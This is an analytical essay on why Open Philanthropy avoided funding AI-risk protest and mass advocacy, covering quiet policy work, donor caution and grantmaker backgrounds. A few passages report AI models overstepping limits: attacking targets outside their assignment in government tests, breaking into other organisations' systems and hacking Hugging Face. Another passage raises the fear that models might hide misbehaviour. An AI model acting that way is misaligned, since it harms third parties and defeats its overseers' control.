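In 2024, Akash made the more serious allegation that he had seen Open Philanthropy "attempt to block or restrain multiple efforts" to explain AI risks plainly to policymakers. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy thought the people involved were the wrong messengers, often because they were too inexperienced, and that the risk of doing damage was too high. He accepted that there was a dilemma, because people who had thought hard about the dangers of advanced AI often knew little about politics, and people with political experience had often only just begun to think about AI. But he believed Open Philanthropy should have supported more people who were willing to be explicit about losing control of AI and the need for regulation.

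He also complained about the culture around Open Philanthropy's grantees, where, he said, people were expected to check with others before they spoke or acted, and those who did something drew more criticism than those who did nothing. He doubted that the 2023 statement on extinction risk would have appeared if its organiser had been deeply involved in that circle, because the organiser would first have had to write a document of at least ten pages defending the plan.

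Akash held between 50 and 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff in 2023, which he described in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Before starting, he consulted about 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer, though many told him that such conversations were important and that hardly anyone was having them. He agreed with part of the case for caution, writing that "you don't want someone doing it poorly".

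The allegation is hard to assess because he named no person, project or date. The silence he found among governance specialists could mean that a powerful funder had discouraged them, or that they had no contacts in Congress. He said that the blocking had become less severe over time, perhaps because Open Philanthropy had begun to value direct advocacy more, and he thought it plausible that its gatekeeping had sometimes prevented harm. These concessions make him more credible, but they don't corroborate his claim.

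Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have publicly answered Akash's claim. Muehlhauser's list of corrections, posted after Akash's comment, comes closest to a reply, but it deals with funding decisions and does not mention discouraging anyone from meeting politicians. Parts of the list do conflict with the idea that the funder wanted its grantees to keep quiet. Muehlhauser wrote that several grantees regularly criticised the leading AI companies in official communications, and that this happened "too infrequently". That doesn't directly contradict Akash, since a funder can welcome criticism of companies from experienced people and still discourage beginners from visiting Congress.

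If the allegation is true, it would help explain why Open Philanthropy made no protest grants. Staff who worried about an inexperienced person in a private meeting would presumably worry more about a crowd of inexperienced people outside an office with cameras present. This is an inference, since Akash was not writing about demonstrations. Caution about messengers also means that fewer people hear the message. Alfour began approaching politicians directly about extinction even though many policy experts had objected to the subject. If most politicians have never heard of the risk, as he believes, an awkward first meeting may be better than none.

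### Information hazards and the fear of a race

People who work on preventing pandemics often worry about information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for risks from spreading true information, such as instructions for making a virus more contagious. The concept fits AI campaigns less well, because a protester who says that AI might kill everyone isn't telling anyone how to cause harm.

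Open Philanthropy does not appear to have publicly given information hazards as a reason for avoiding protest or mass advocacy on AI, so attributing this reason to the funder is an inference. In 2016, Karnofsky did not include them among his examples of ways to do harm, and Muehlhauser did not raise them in his posts of 2020 and 2024.

The best support for that inference is Karnofsky's essay *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), which he published on his own blog in January 2023, while he was still one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives. He imagined somebody trying to convince a friend that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it too hastily would be dangerous. The first point is easier to understand, so the friend may accept it and miss the second. The friend then decides that the right people or countries must build powerful AI first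 and rushes to help them, which makes the danger worse even though the original message was true.

Karnofsky was most worried about governments, especially their national security officials, whom he considered obsessed with staying ahead of other countries. He said he had seen something like this story happen in "multiple significant instances", but felt he shouldn't give examples, so readers can't check them. He also mentioned the argument that efforts to raise awareness of AI risk had done more harm than good by attracting investment to AI. He disagreed, because he thought that without those efforts the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would have been preparing for it.

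He also feared that simplified slogans such as "AI development should be illegal!", which is close to Stop AI's position, might backfire by making important ideas seem annoying. If the public knew only that AI was dangerous, people might also conclude that the problem was solved once companies trained their systems to stop misbehaving visibly, even if the systems had only learned to hide their misbehavior. He wanted audiences to understand the subject well enough to defend their opinion in a detailed argument, and he generally preferred repeated conversations between people who know each other to "viral blasts".

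Most rallies would fail that test. Yet the essay was an appeal for more public communication. Karnofsky thought almost anyone could help, including by posting on social media, and he was happy for unusually skilled people to try for a mass audience. He wanted to spread the message that AI companies should have to show a powerful system is safe before they release it, which would suit a campaign quite well. He even said that by default he would favour slowing everything down, if that were possible. He was addressing people with an audience and did not discuss grants, so the essay shows how one of Open Philanthropy's leaders thought about public messages, but not why the organisation funded or refused any particular group.

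The fear of encouraging a race also applies less to PauseAI than to most people who talk about AI. PauseAI demands an international halt, so its message centres on the danger of haste, whereas AI companies advertise the power of their products every day. Someone who learns about AI from a protest may still come away thinking only that it is powerful, but they will at least have heard that rushing to build it is dangerous.

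Politicians who worry about AI don't all worry about the same thing. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, each member present described their anxieties about the technology and the discussion turned to existential fears, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, was concerned that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. Others might worry more about a system that had no moral objections to lethal action.

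## The case for quiet policy work and access to both parties

An expert who briefs a politician in private can explain a complicated danger at length and correct misunderstandings immediately, which isn't possible with a protest sign. The Nunn-Lugar law, the success story in Muehlhauser's 2020 post, resulted from one such briefing.

### The report on Soviet nuclear weapons

In late 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Over a million of its citizens worked at nuclear facilities, and many were in financial trouble. Harvard physicist Ash Carter and several colleagues wrote a report for the task force funded by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations. They warned that if even 0.01 percent of the weapons (about three) went astray, the result could be the worst destruction since Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

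The president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for Carter to present the findings to Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". According to the history Open Philanthropy published, Carter stayed after the meeting to draft the bill with three Senate aides. Nunn recalled that he and Lugar then brought in other senators and built a consensus within three or four weeks. The Senate passed the bill 86 to 8.

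Public opinion was, if anything, an obstacle. Earlier that autumn Nunn and a colleague in the House had proposed spending $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union, but had to withdraw the proposal because other members feared voters who wanted the money spent at home. The Nunn-Lugar programme lasted more than two decades without a popular movement behind it, and Congress extended it to other weapons and countries.

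The briefing also had advantages that an AI briefing would lack. Nunn, Lugar and their aides were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived, so he was helping people who had mostly made up their minds. The law paid for another country to dismantle its weapons, and no large American company stood to lose money. An analyst who persuades a senator that AI developers need a licence would still face opposition from some of the richest companies in the world.

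Muehlhauser offered the law only as an example of impact, but he also wrote that stories like this "help inspire and inform" Open Philanthropy's AI grants. His remark gives some support to the inference that the funder took the episode as a model for quiet work.

### What Muehlhauser credited to quiet work

Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, later wrote on the effective altruism forum that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks "comes from dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years", and not from "splashy public communications". His examples were the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI, AI companies' own safety policies, American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and some technical research.

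He wrote this between November 2024 and July 2025. On 14 November 2024, lukeprog opened the thread and, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the European Union published the first draft of the code. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* dates the final version to 10 July 2025, and he is unlikely to have called it a draft after that. The post probably came early in that period, since it directly follows his replies in the exchange about Good Ventures.

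Muehlhauser's post also supported public argument, which people who quote its remark about quiet work tend to leave out. He was responding to Yudkowsky, whose message is that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Muehlhauser thought people who believe this should make their arguments "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest barrier to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. He also called public argument a small part of the work needed, and said it might be necessary but was far from sufficient.

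Muehlhauser, who had run Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, before joining Open Philanthropy, shared much of Yudkowsky's concern. He wrote that since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to think that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he was less sure once he took account of other people's opinions. He said that he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone could be about technologies that nobody yet understood. This was his personal view, and he said that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional one.

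Open Philanthropy spent little on creating political will, which seems odd if that was what the world lacked most. Muehlhauser's partial explanation was that public argument could achieve only so much while the evidence was unclear, AI had automated little of the economy and AI failures had killed few people. On this view, funding campaigns would have had little effect until events made the danger easier to see.

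Another possible answer is that the political will is missing among a fairly small number of people. *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum essay, argues that good safety practices already exist and that companies and governments don't apply them because the 100 to 1,000 people with the most influence over AI policy mostly don't believe there is a problem. A funder could try to reach most of them through briefings. A mass campaign would be a less direct way to persuade them, unless they pay attention only to what voters care about.

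Each side also believes its own way of arguing is more persuasive. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares describes one camp as hoping that moderation will preserve good relations with universities, industry and government. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might rise up if somebody stated the danger plainly. The reviewer thought both camps were sincere, and that it was a coincidence that each considered its honest opinion the better publicity.

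Several items on Muehlhauser's list followed a burst of publicity, which weakens the list as evidence for quiet work. The pause letter and the statement on extinction came out in the spring of 2023. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy that September, and Britain and the United States announced the first safety institutes in November, around the time of a summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park. European legislators were adding the duties that the code explains during the same year. Officials and researchers did the detailed work out of public view, but the publicity may have given them the chance to do it. Only the chip controls, which began in October 2022, clearly came before the publicity. Muehlhauser acknowledged part of this when he noted that years-old writings about AI risk had influenced many of the people involved.

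He also assumed that the items were progress. One reader, whose reply appears in *All of lukeprog's Comments + Replies*, guessed without much confidence that these efforts had done more harm than good, and thought this was connected to the fact that they happened "in backrooms", often among people who could not be open about their motives. An analyst who fears human extinction but talks to officials only about Chinese competition may get a policy adopted for a reason that later works against safety.

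### The same achievements in late 2026

Britain and the United States have kept their AI safety institutes but renamed them, and may have changed their purpose. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to test models, including Chinese ones.

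The British institute is still doing useful work. In September 2026 The Next Web reported, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, that the institute had tested OpenAI's most capable model before release. With OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29 percent of simulated runs. But the institute depends on companies to let it test unreleased models, and no British law obliges them to.

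The European code has become firmer since Muehlhauser mentioned it. It sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, and interface's *From Code to Compliance* calls it the first major effort to turn broad safety principles into enforceable measures. Most leading companies agreed to sign it. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Week in AI Governance*, xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. He thought even Anthropic would have to improve its practices.

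interface warned that the code's success would depend on political will and on whether regulators had the capacity to enforce it. There has been little time to find out, because the Act gave the European Commission the power to fine these developers only from August 2026. Legislators have meanwhile eased other parts of the Act. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that they had postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

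Company policies have weakened on the promise to pause, which was the main attraction of the responsible scaling policies that Karnofsky promoted. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No regulator could object, because the promise had always been voluntary.

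The policies have some value. OpenAI's framework led it to restrict access to its newest model's hacking abilities in September 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), though only after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

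The designers of the chip controls reasoned that the United States could cut China off from advanced chips because American and allied companies dominate the most advanced steps in making them. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* describes how the Biden administration tightened the original rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024 to close loopholes. Philanthropy had some influence on the controls. Jason Matheny, the first director of the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy funded, took a senior technology post in Biden's White House, and a colleague who had studied the chip supply chain joined the National Security Council.

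President Trump relaxed the rules in December 2025, after months of open lobbying by Nvidia. He announced that the company could sell its H200 chip, previously too powerful to export to China, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. He did not change the controls on chipmaking equipment. H200 sales in China seem to have been small. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (August 2026) reported that Nvidia's latest forecast assumed no data-centre revenue from China, although Beijing's discouragement of American chips may explain that as well as US policy does.

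People worried about AI disagree about whether partially lifting the controls was bad. Some had opposed the controls from the start because they thought the rules would encourage an arms race. alesziegler, in *alesziegler's Quick takes*, asked whether the partial lifting might be good for humanity and found the arguments against it unconvincing, but admitted to having little confidence. It is no easier to know whether success will help in quiet policy work than in a campaign.

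Muehlhauser's examples have a mixed record, and the code has lasted best because it is backed by law. A president could loosen the chip rules, and a company could rewrite its own policy, without anyone else's approval. Few voters had heard of either, so Trump and Anthropic faced little political backlash. But the Nunn-Lugar programme also had no popular following, and it lasted for decades. Quiet work seems able to produce durable results if it ends in legislation and no powerful group has much reason to attack it. With strict rules for AI companies, some powerful group will usually have much reason to attack.

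At least once, public attention has protected AI regulation that a powerful industry wanted to overturn. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress, supported by much of the industry, tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Governors, child-safety groups, musicians and populist conservatives objected loudly, and in July the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he couldn't cancel them himself as he had cancelled Biden's executive order on AI.

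Visible accidents may move legislators more than briefings or campaigns. *AI #179 Part 2*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, discusses a 15-page bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in a crisis. Its supporters cited the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company, Hugging Face. Mowshowitz noted that a company could easily afford the maximum fine of about $20 million a day if the alternative was to stop selling its model. A sponsor who wanted to raise the maximum fine would need expert drafting help and probably some public pressure.

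### Advice that both parties will hear

Supporters of quiet policy work also argue that it helps advisers keep the trust of both parties. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, so an AI law will usually need support from both parties. Control of Congress and the White House also changes every few years. An adviser whom Republicans regard as a Democratic activist will lose their attention immediately, and will lose any remaining influence when Republicans next take power. Advisers who seem nonpartisan can keep their contacts, provided that politicians in each party believe they would give the other the same advice.

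Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that almost all of the American work Open Philanthropy funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan, and that it engaged with policymakers on both sides. He didn't consider reducing catastrophic risk from AI an inherently liberal or conservative goal. He did not say that protest would threaten this approach, but one can infer that it might. Demonstrations could attract people with other political commitments, reporters could associate the cause with those commitments, and officials on the other side could stop listening.

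Protest can tie a cause to one party, as Just Stop Oil's experience with Conservative ministers and voters suggests, but which party depends on who protests. The Tea Party was also a protest movement, and it pulled Republicans towards its own position.

AI was also a less partisan subject than climate change. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. That October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than marching together, but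 the demand was close to PauseAI's and did not put off either side.

Quiet policy work can become partisan too. Experts and officials wrote Biden's 2023 executive order on AI without any marches, but it became a Democratic policy because a Democratic president signed it. An executive order, unlike a bill, can't have sponsors from both parties. One advocate who was still meeting Republican congressional staff in 2025 found that they weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. He attributed their party's opposition to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done. He had advised the field to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, and felt it had ignored him.

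Muehlhauser acknowledged that most people working on AI policy, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded them, were personally left of centre and had more contacts on that side. He considered work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected", although Good Ventures had declined to fund some kinds of it. The donors were not neutral either, since Moskovitz and Tuna had pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump. Nonpartisan advice was a real aim, and many grantees probably gave it, but after the 2024 election the field had to approach a Republican government through mostly Democratic contacts.

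### Funded fellows in Congress

A weakness of quiet influence is that it looks sinister when described in a newspaper. In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical expertise in government for a year or two.

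The article's critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to remote catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also suspected that licensing rules would protect leading developers from smaller competitors. The funder had personal and financial ties to two of those leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellows were serving a donor's agenda. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan, and the offices that take fellows choose them and direct their work. Such arrangements are common, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. A legislator who knows little about AI may have no other way to get expert help. lukeprog later cited the Horizon fellows as an example of people paid by Good Ventures who regularly worked with Republicans.

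These are fair answers to the charge of secret control, but they don't remove the concern about selection. A fellow can be honest and still have a job in the Senate because a particular donor thought AI catastrophe deserved more attention. Open Philanthropy paid for the programme expecting the fellows to make a difference.

That December, Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped shape Biden's executive order. The same month, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote jointly to the government's standards agency. They questioned how it planned to choose outside groups for AI safety research and described the existing research as often self-referential.

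### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

The criticism in 2023 came largely from people who wanted AI rules but disagreed with Open Philanthropy's priorities. After Trump's election, most of it came from opponents of regulation. In November 2024, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British grantee of Open Philanthropy, should have registered as a foreign agent.

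David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, went further in a May 2025 episode of his podcast, All-In. The episode had "EA Cult Returns" in its title, and in it he linked effective altruist donors, former Biden officials and Anthropic as parts of one effort to control AI. That October he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of its regulator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company agreed with the administration on many subjects and that AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics".

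Others brought money or official power to the dispute. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a super PAC that started with more than $100 million. Its leaders said they faced a "vast force" trying to slow AI down. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism when it refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. Anthropic isn't one of the funder's grantees, but officials who attacked the company often equated it with the effective altruism movement.

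Muehlhauser had already answered some of these charges in his list of corrections. He wrote that he and his colleagues had directed money to groups that regularly proposed policies nearly all the leading AI companies seemed to oppose, which would make little sense if the aim were to help those companies capture a regulator. He also denied that Open Philanthropy was hostile to technology. It funded scientific research and worked on innovation policy, and he considered most technological progress beneficial, with exceptions such as nuclear weapons, synthetic pathogens and superhuman AI.

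Open Philanthropy's quiet approach explains the coverage of Horizon fairly well, since nobody could have written that article about a group that protested openly. It is a weaker explanation for the opposition from Sacks and the super PAC. They opposed AI rules for commercial and ideological reasons, and would probably have fought anyone who seemed likely to succeed. They also complained about fear-mongering, and a public campaign would have produced more alarming messages. PauseAI drew less of this opposition, but it also had much less influence and money.

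Still, the funder's approach let its opponents point to a handful of wealthy donors, advisers who moved between grantees and government, and a field in which many people knew each other socially. A legislator accused of doing a billionaire's bidding would find it helpful to point to large numbers of ordinary voters who wanted the same rules, but that was harder to do.

Open Philanthropy could not have solved this problem just by funding a movement. If Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, had been PauseAI's main funder, opponents would have called its members paid protesters, and the charge would have been partly true. Muehlhauser wrote that some organisations can have more impact if most or all of their money comes from someone other than Good Ventures. His examples were policy groups outside the United States and groups that wanted to avoid the funder's ties to AI companies. The point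 applies more strongly to a group whose influence depends on looking like a popular movement.

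## Explanations from outside: the donor's preferences, the staff and the AI companies

Many critics think Open Philanthropy's published reasons leave out the ones that mattered. Some say Moskovitz didn't want his name attached to controversial groups. Others blame grantmakers who came from research and were comfortable funding more of it, or close ties to the AI company Anthropic that made the funder reluctant to pay for protests against it. The main critics had lost Open Philanthropy's funding or failed to get it, so they knew something about how the funder worked but had a grievance against it.

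### Habryka's account of a cautious donor

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. In a 2024 comment that he labelled as speculation, he claimed that Open Philanthropy now wanted grantees on catastrophic risk who posed no danger to its image. In his account, they had to show "good judgement" in public, avoid saying weird or controversial things, and not strain Moskovitz's relationships with other people. He wrote that nobody would tell applicants this, because admitting it would look bad too, and that groups that didn't work it out for themselves would get less and less money.

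Habryka was "quite confident of the broad trends" but warned that he was more likely than usual to have got things wrong. He listed many people and organisations that he thought could no longer get grants for the work they considered most important. One reader called part of this "obviously false" because several of those people worked for AI companies or governments and no longer needed grants. Habryka added some exceptions of his own within hours.

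In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode co-hosted by Timothy Telleen-Lawton, Habryka said Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation in mid-2023 or early 2024. From then on, he said, a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts admitted that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written one, which the hosts included at the end.

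If Habryka has the date right, the donor's worries can't explain why Open Philanthropy made no protest grants before 2023, but they would matter for the years when PauseAI existed and needed money.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures confirmed part of this story. In 2024 it announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", worth less than 5 percent of its yearly grants and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. By default, it would also no longer expand into new causes. It said that working on so many subjects had "stretched us too thin", and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt "more bought in" to. Good Ventures, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and it accepted that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

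The announcement didn't name the abandoned areas. Commenters on *An update from Good Ventures*, the forum post in which Berger passed on the news, listed wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. Habryka said that Lightcone had lost funding too, and that several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed the policy worked like a blacklist, so that a group active in one of these areas could lose its money for everything else.

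Some grantees lost substantial funding. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* includes an account from Rethink Priorities, a research group. Good Ventures had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months through grants on invertebrates and wild animals. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding.

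Protest was not among the areas that commenters identified. But Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, warned in his post that it would now have "a higher bar for recommending grants that could draw on limited Good Ventures bandwidth". Habryka insisted that staff could no longer make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants. Berger publicly agreed that the donor's limits were ruling out a "non-trivial" share, though he thought it a matter of judgement whether the change was "huge". These limits are a stated reason for turning down any group that would take up a lot of the donors' attention, as a protest group probably would.

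### Moskovitz's own explanation

Moskovitz spent hours answering critics under Berger's post. He asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing, because he felt they kept reducing his reasons to public relations. He called "PR risk" "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He was also limited by "energy, attention, stress, political influence", which he described as "more finite than capital".

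One of his examples was anxiety, in an election year, about "potential retribution from our national political work". Another was insect welfare, which he had long considered without becoming convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred to leave it to a donor who felt strongly about it. He said the cuts were roughly to areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential".

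He had also stopped trusting other people to choose grants for him. "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either," he wrote. He wanted "agency over our grants", and complained about finding out that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. He said he no longer wanted to be responsible for the community around LessWrong "even if it seems to have positive EV", or expected value. A grantmaker could therefore have failed to persuade him even after showing him that a grant would probably do good.

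Several readers suggested that Moskovitz give a large sum to an independent organisation, which could then fund controversial work without involving him. He had once proposed something similar, but the staff convinced him that the public would still blame him for whatever the organisation funded. In 2019 his foundation had supported a group that later backed Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz, even though the grant was for unrelated work and he hadn't voted for Boudin, and a public clarification helped only a little.

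Readers disagree about whether this confirms Habryka's account. Moskovitz called one of Habryka's statements about reputation and "weird" projects "basically right", then took it back because he felt everybody had misunderstood what he was agreeing with. One reader, commenting on a repost of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, argued that "reputation" was an oversimplification that made Moskovitz look bad. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but confirmed the general picture.

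The reader's argument is more convincing. Reputation was clearly one concern, but a donor who doesn't want to fund things he disapproves of would make many of the same cuts even if no journalist ever found out. Good Ventures also kept funding the work that attracted the most criticism. As another commenter pointed out, hardly any of the hostile press coverage was about shrimp. Most of it was about AI risk and FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruist causes. Moskovitz answered that he belonged to "the 'less is less' school of PR".

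### Would such a donor fund protesters?

Moskovitz was explaining cuts to existing programmes, so applying his reasons to protest is an inference, though a fairly strong one. A protest group needs little money, but it would take up as much of the donors' attention as a much larger grant, and they would have to answer for whatever its members shouted or wrote on their signs. In a later reply to Gooen, in *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*, somebody who appears to be Moskovitz complained about being held responsible for people he couldn't control. He could withhold money afterwards, but he couldn't have stopped Bankman-Fried from going on podcasts, and he would have had no more control over a crowd outside OpenAI.

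However, the same donors continued to pay for public pressure on behalf of farm animals. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* says corporate campaigns "continue to occupy a large part of our work" on animal welfare, and one grantee had just won 141 new cage-free commitments. Moskovitz evidently didn't object to aggressive campaigning as such. The difference may be the "low conviction" half of his test. He was confident enough that hens should be out of cages to put up with some unpleasantness, but he wasn't convinced that AI development should stop. If so, his caution was partly the same doubt about PauseAI's demand that Muehlhauser and Karnofsky had expressed, with less patience for the trouble that acting on the demand might bring.

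The donors' party politics explain much less. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was so active in the Democratic Party. Muehlhauser confirmed a vaguer and narrower restriction. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for right-of-centre work, "maybe tens of millions", but his team had found only a few good opportunities after years of looking.

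Habryka suspected that Muehlhauser's team never met most of the people who could do this work, partly because of the funder's earlier choices. Both could be right, because if conservatives expect the largest funder to refuse them, few will start organisations, and its staff will then truthfully report a shortage of applicants. In October 2025, according to Berger's update to his post, Good Ventures became willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, and to consider research on digital minds again.

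But a donor's reluctance to fund conservatives could leave a gap in AI policy without affecting PauseAI, which isn't a conservative group. One reader of Habryka's original comment imagined two new funders, one leaning right and one leaning left, that could support whatever Good Ventures wouldn't, and assigned PauseAI to the left-leaning one.

### A census of grantmakers

Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund. He counted three researchers for every advocate in AI governance, and in 2025 he argued that one cause was the background of the people who decide on AI safety grants. Most of them came from research, he said, so they understood researchers' proposals better and enjoyed researchers' company more.

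He tested this by reading the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of grantmakers at five funders: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. He defined an advocacy expert as someone with the equivalent of several years' full-time work in politics or government after college, including at least one job persuading others to adopt a political position. He counted each person with about two to four years of advocacy work, or an unclear record, as half an expert, and each person with about a year of internships or side projects as 15 percent of an expert.

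| Background | Number | Counted as advocacy experts | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear advocacy expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Some incidental political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

This gave him 3.8 researchers for every advocacy expert. The weights are arbitrary, and the close calls seem to include unfilled jobs at Longview, but researchers outnumber advocacy experts however the close calls are weighted. The ratio would be about 2.2 if all five counted as full advocacy experts and none as researchers, and 8.6 if all five counted as researchers.

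Green-Lowe's explanation of what caused the imbalance in grants is weaker. He found four researchers for every advocate among the grantmakers and three for every advocate among the people they funded, and he thought the first ratio had produced the second. But a funder that had already decided to support research would naturally hire people who could judge it. He also pooled the five funders, so his totals can't show whether those with more political experience gave more to advocacy. And because he led an organization that had been turned down for funding, he had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation in which the grantmakers were unqualified.

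Green-Lowe had some support from Open Philanthropy itself, which had warned in 2016 that its way of working could leave many decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views". Grantmakers did consult outsiders with political experience, but Green-Lowe thought many of these were friends who had only recently arrived in Washington. He also doubted that a grantmaker would follow a consultant's advice and overrule a manager who was in the office every day.

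Green-Lowe saw the same insularity in how grantmakers made decisions. He had spent five years running competitions for homelessness grants, where judges used a written scoring guide. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and three for getting its clients health insurance. Applicants could see why they had won or lost. He found no such guides at the AI funders, and feared that grantmakers without written criteria would come to favour whatever felt comfortable.

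Written criteria would have made favouritism easier to spot, but they couldn't have settled whether PauseAI deserved a grant. Somebody would first have had to decide whether progress towards an international halt should count for or against an applicant, and by how much.

Green-Lowe sent drafts to all five funders a week before publication. Several corrected his facts, but in his opinion none answered the main criticism. One grantmaker warned that public complaints could make it harder to recruit people with political experience, the people Green-Lowe wanted the funders to hire. Green-Lowe credited Open Philanthropy with hiring a governance expert in April 2025, though he thought one wasn't enough.

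Even if he is right about the bias, more political experience might not have helped protesters. He wanted funders to hire people who knew how Washington worked, but a former congressional aide might have thought a demonstration outside an AI company was a waste of money. Open Philanthropy's animal welfare team had also judged public campaigns for years, so the AI team could have asked them whether PauseAI was well run.

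The Survival and Flourishing Fund fits his theory a little better. He rated it above average for political experience, and it has funded PauseAI US, the American branch of the movement. But some of the fund's advisers are anonymous, so he couldn't check their backgrounds, and Tallinn, its main donor, may simply have different preferences from Moskovitz.

### Elmore's allegation about Anthropic

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, accused Open Philanthropy of favoring Anthropic. When a commenter said her group's difficulty raising money suggested that the major funders weren't excited about it, she replied that it had many funders, and that Open Philanthropy "gave me the runaround bc they want Anthropic to win". She gave no evidence there for that motive. The commenter agreed to drop the remark and noted that a refusal could mean anything from strong opposition to a narrow decision against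 funding.

The allegation draws on well-documented ties. Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. In a passage quoted by Stephen Fowler, a critic of the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Fowler concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should make decisions about AI safety again.

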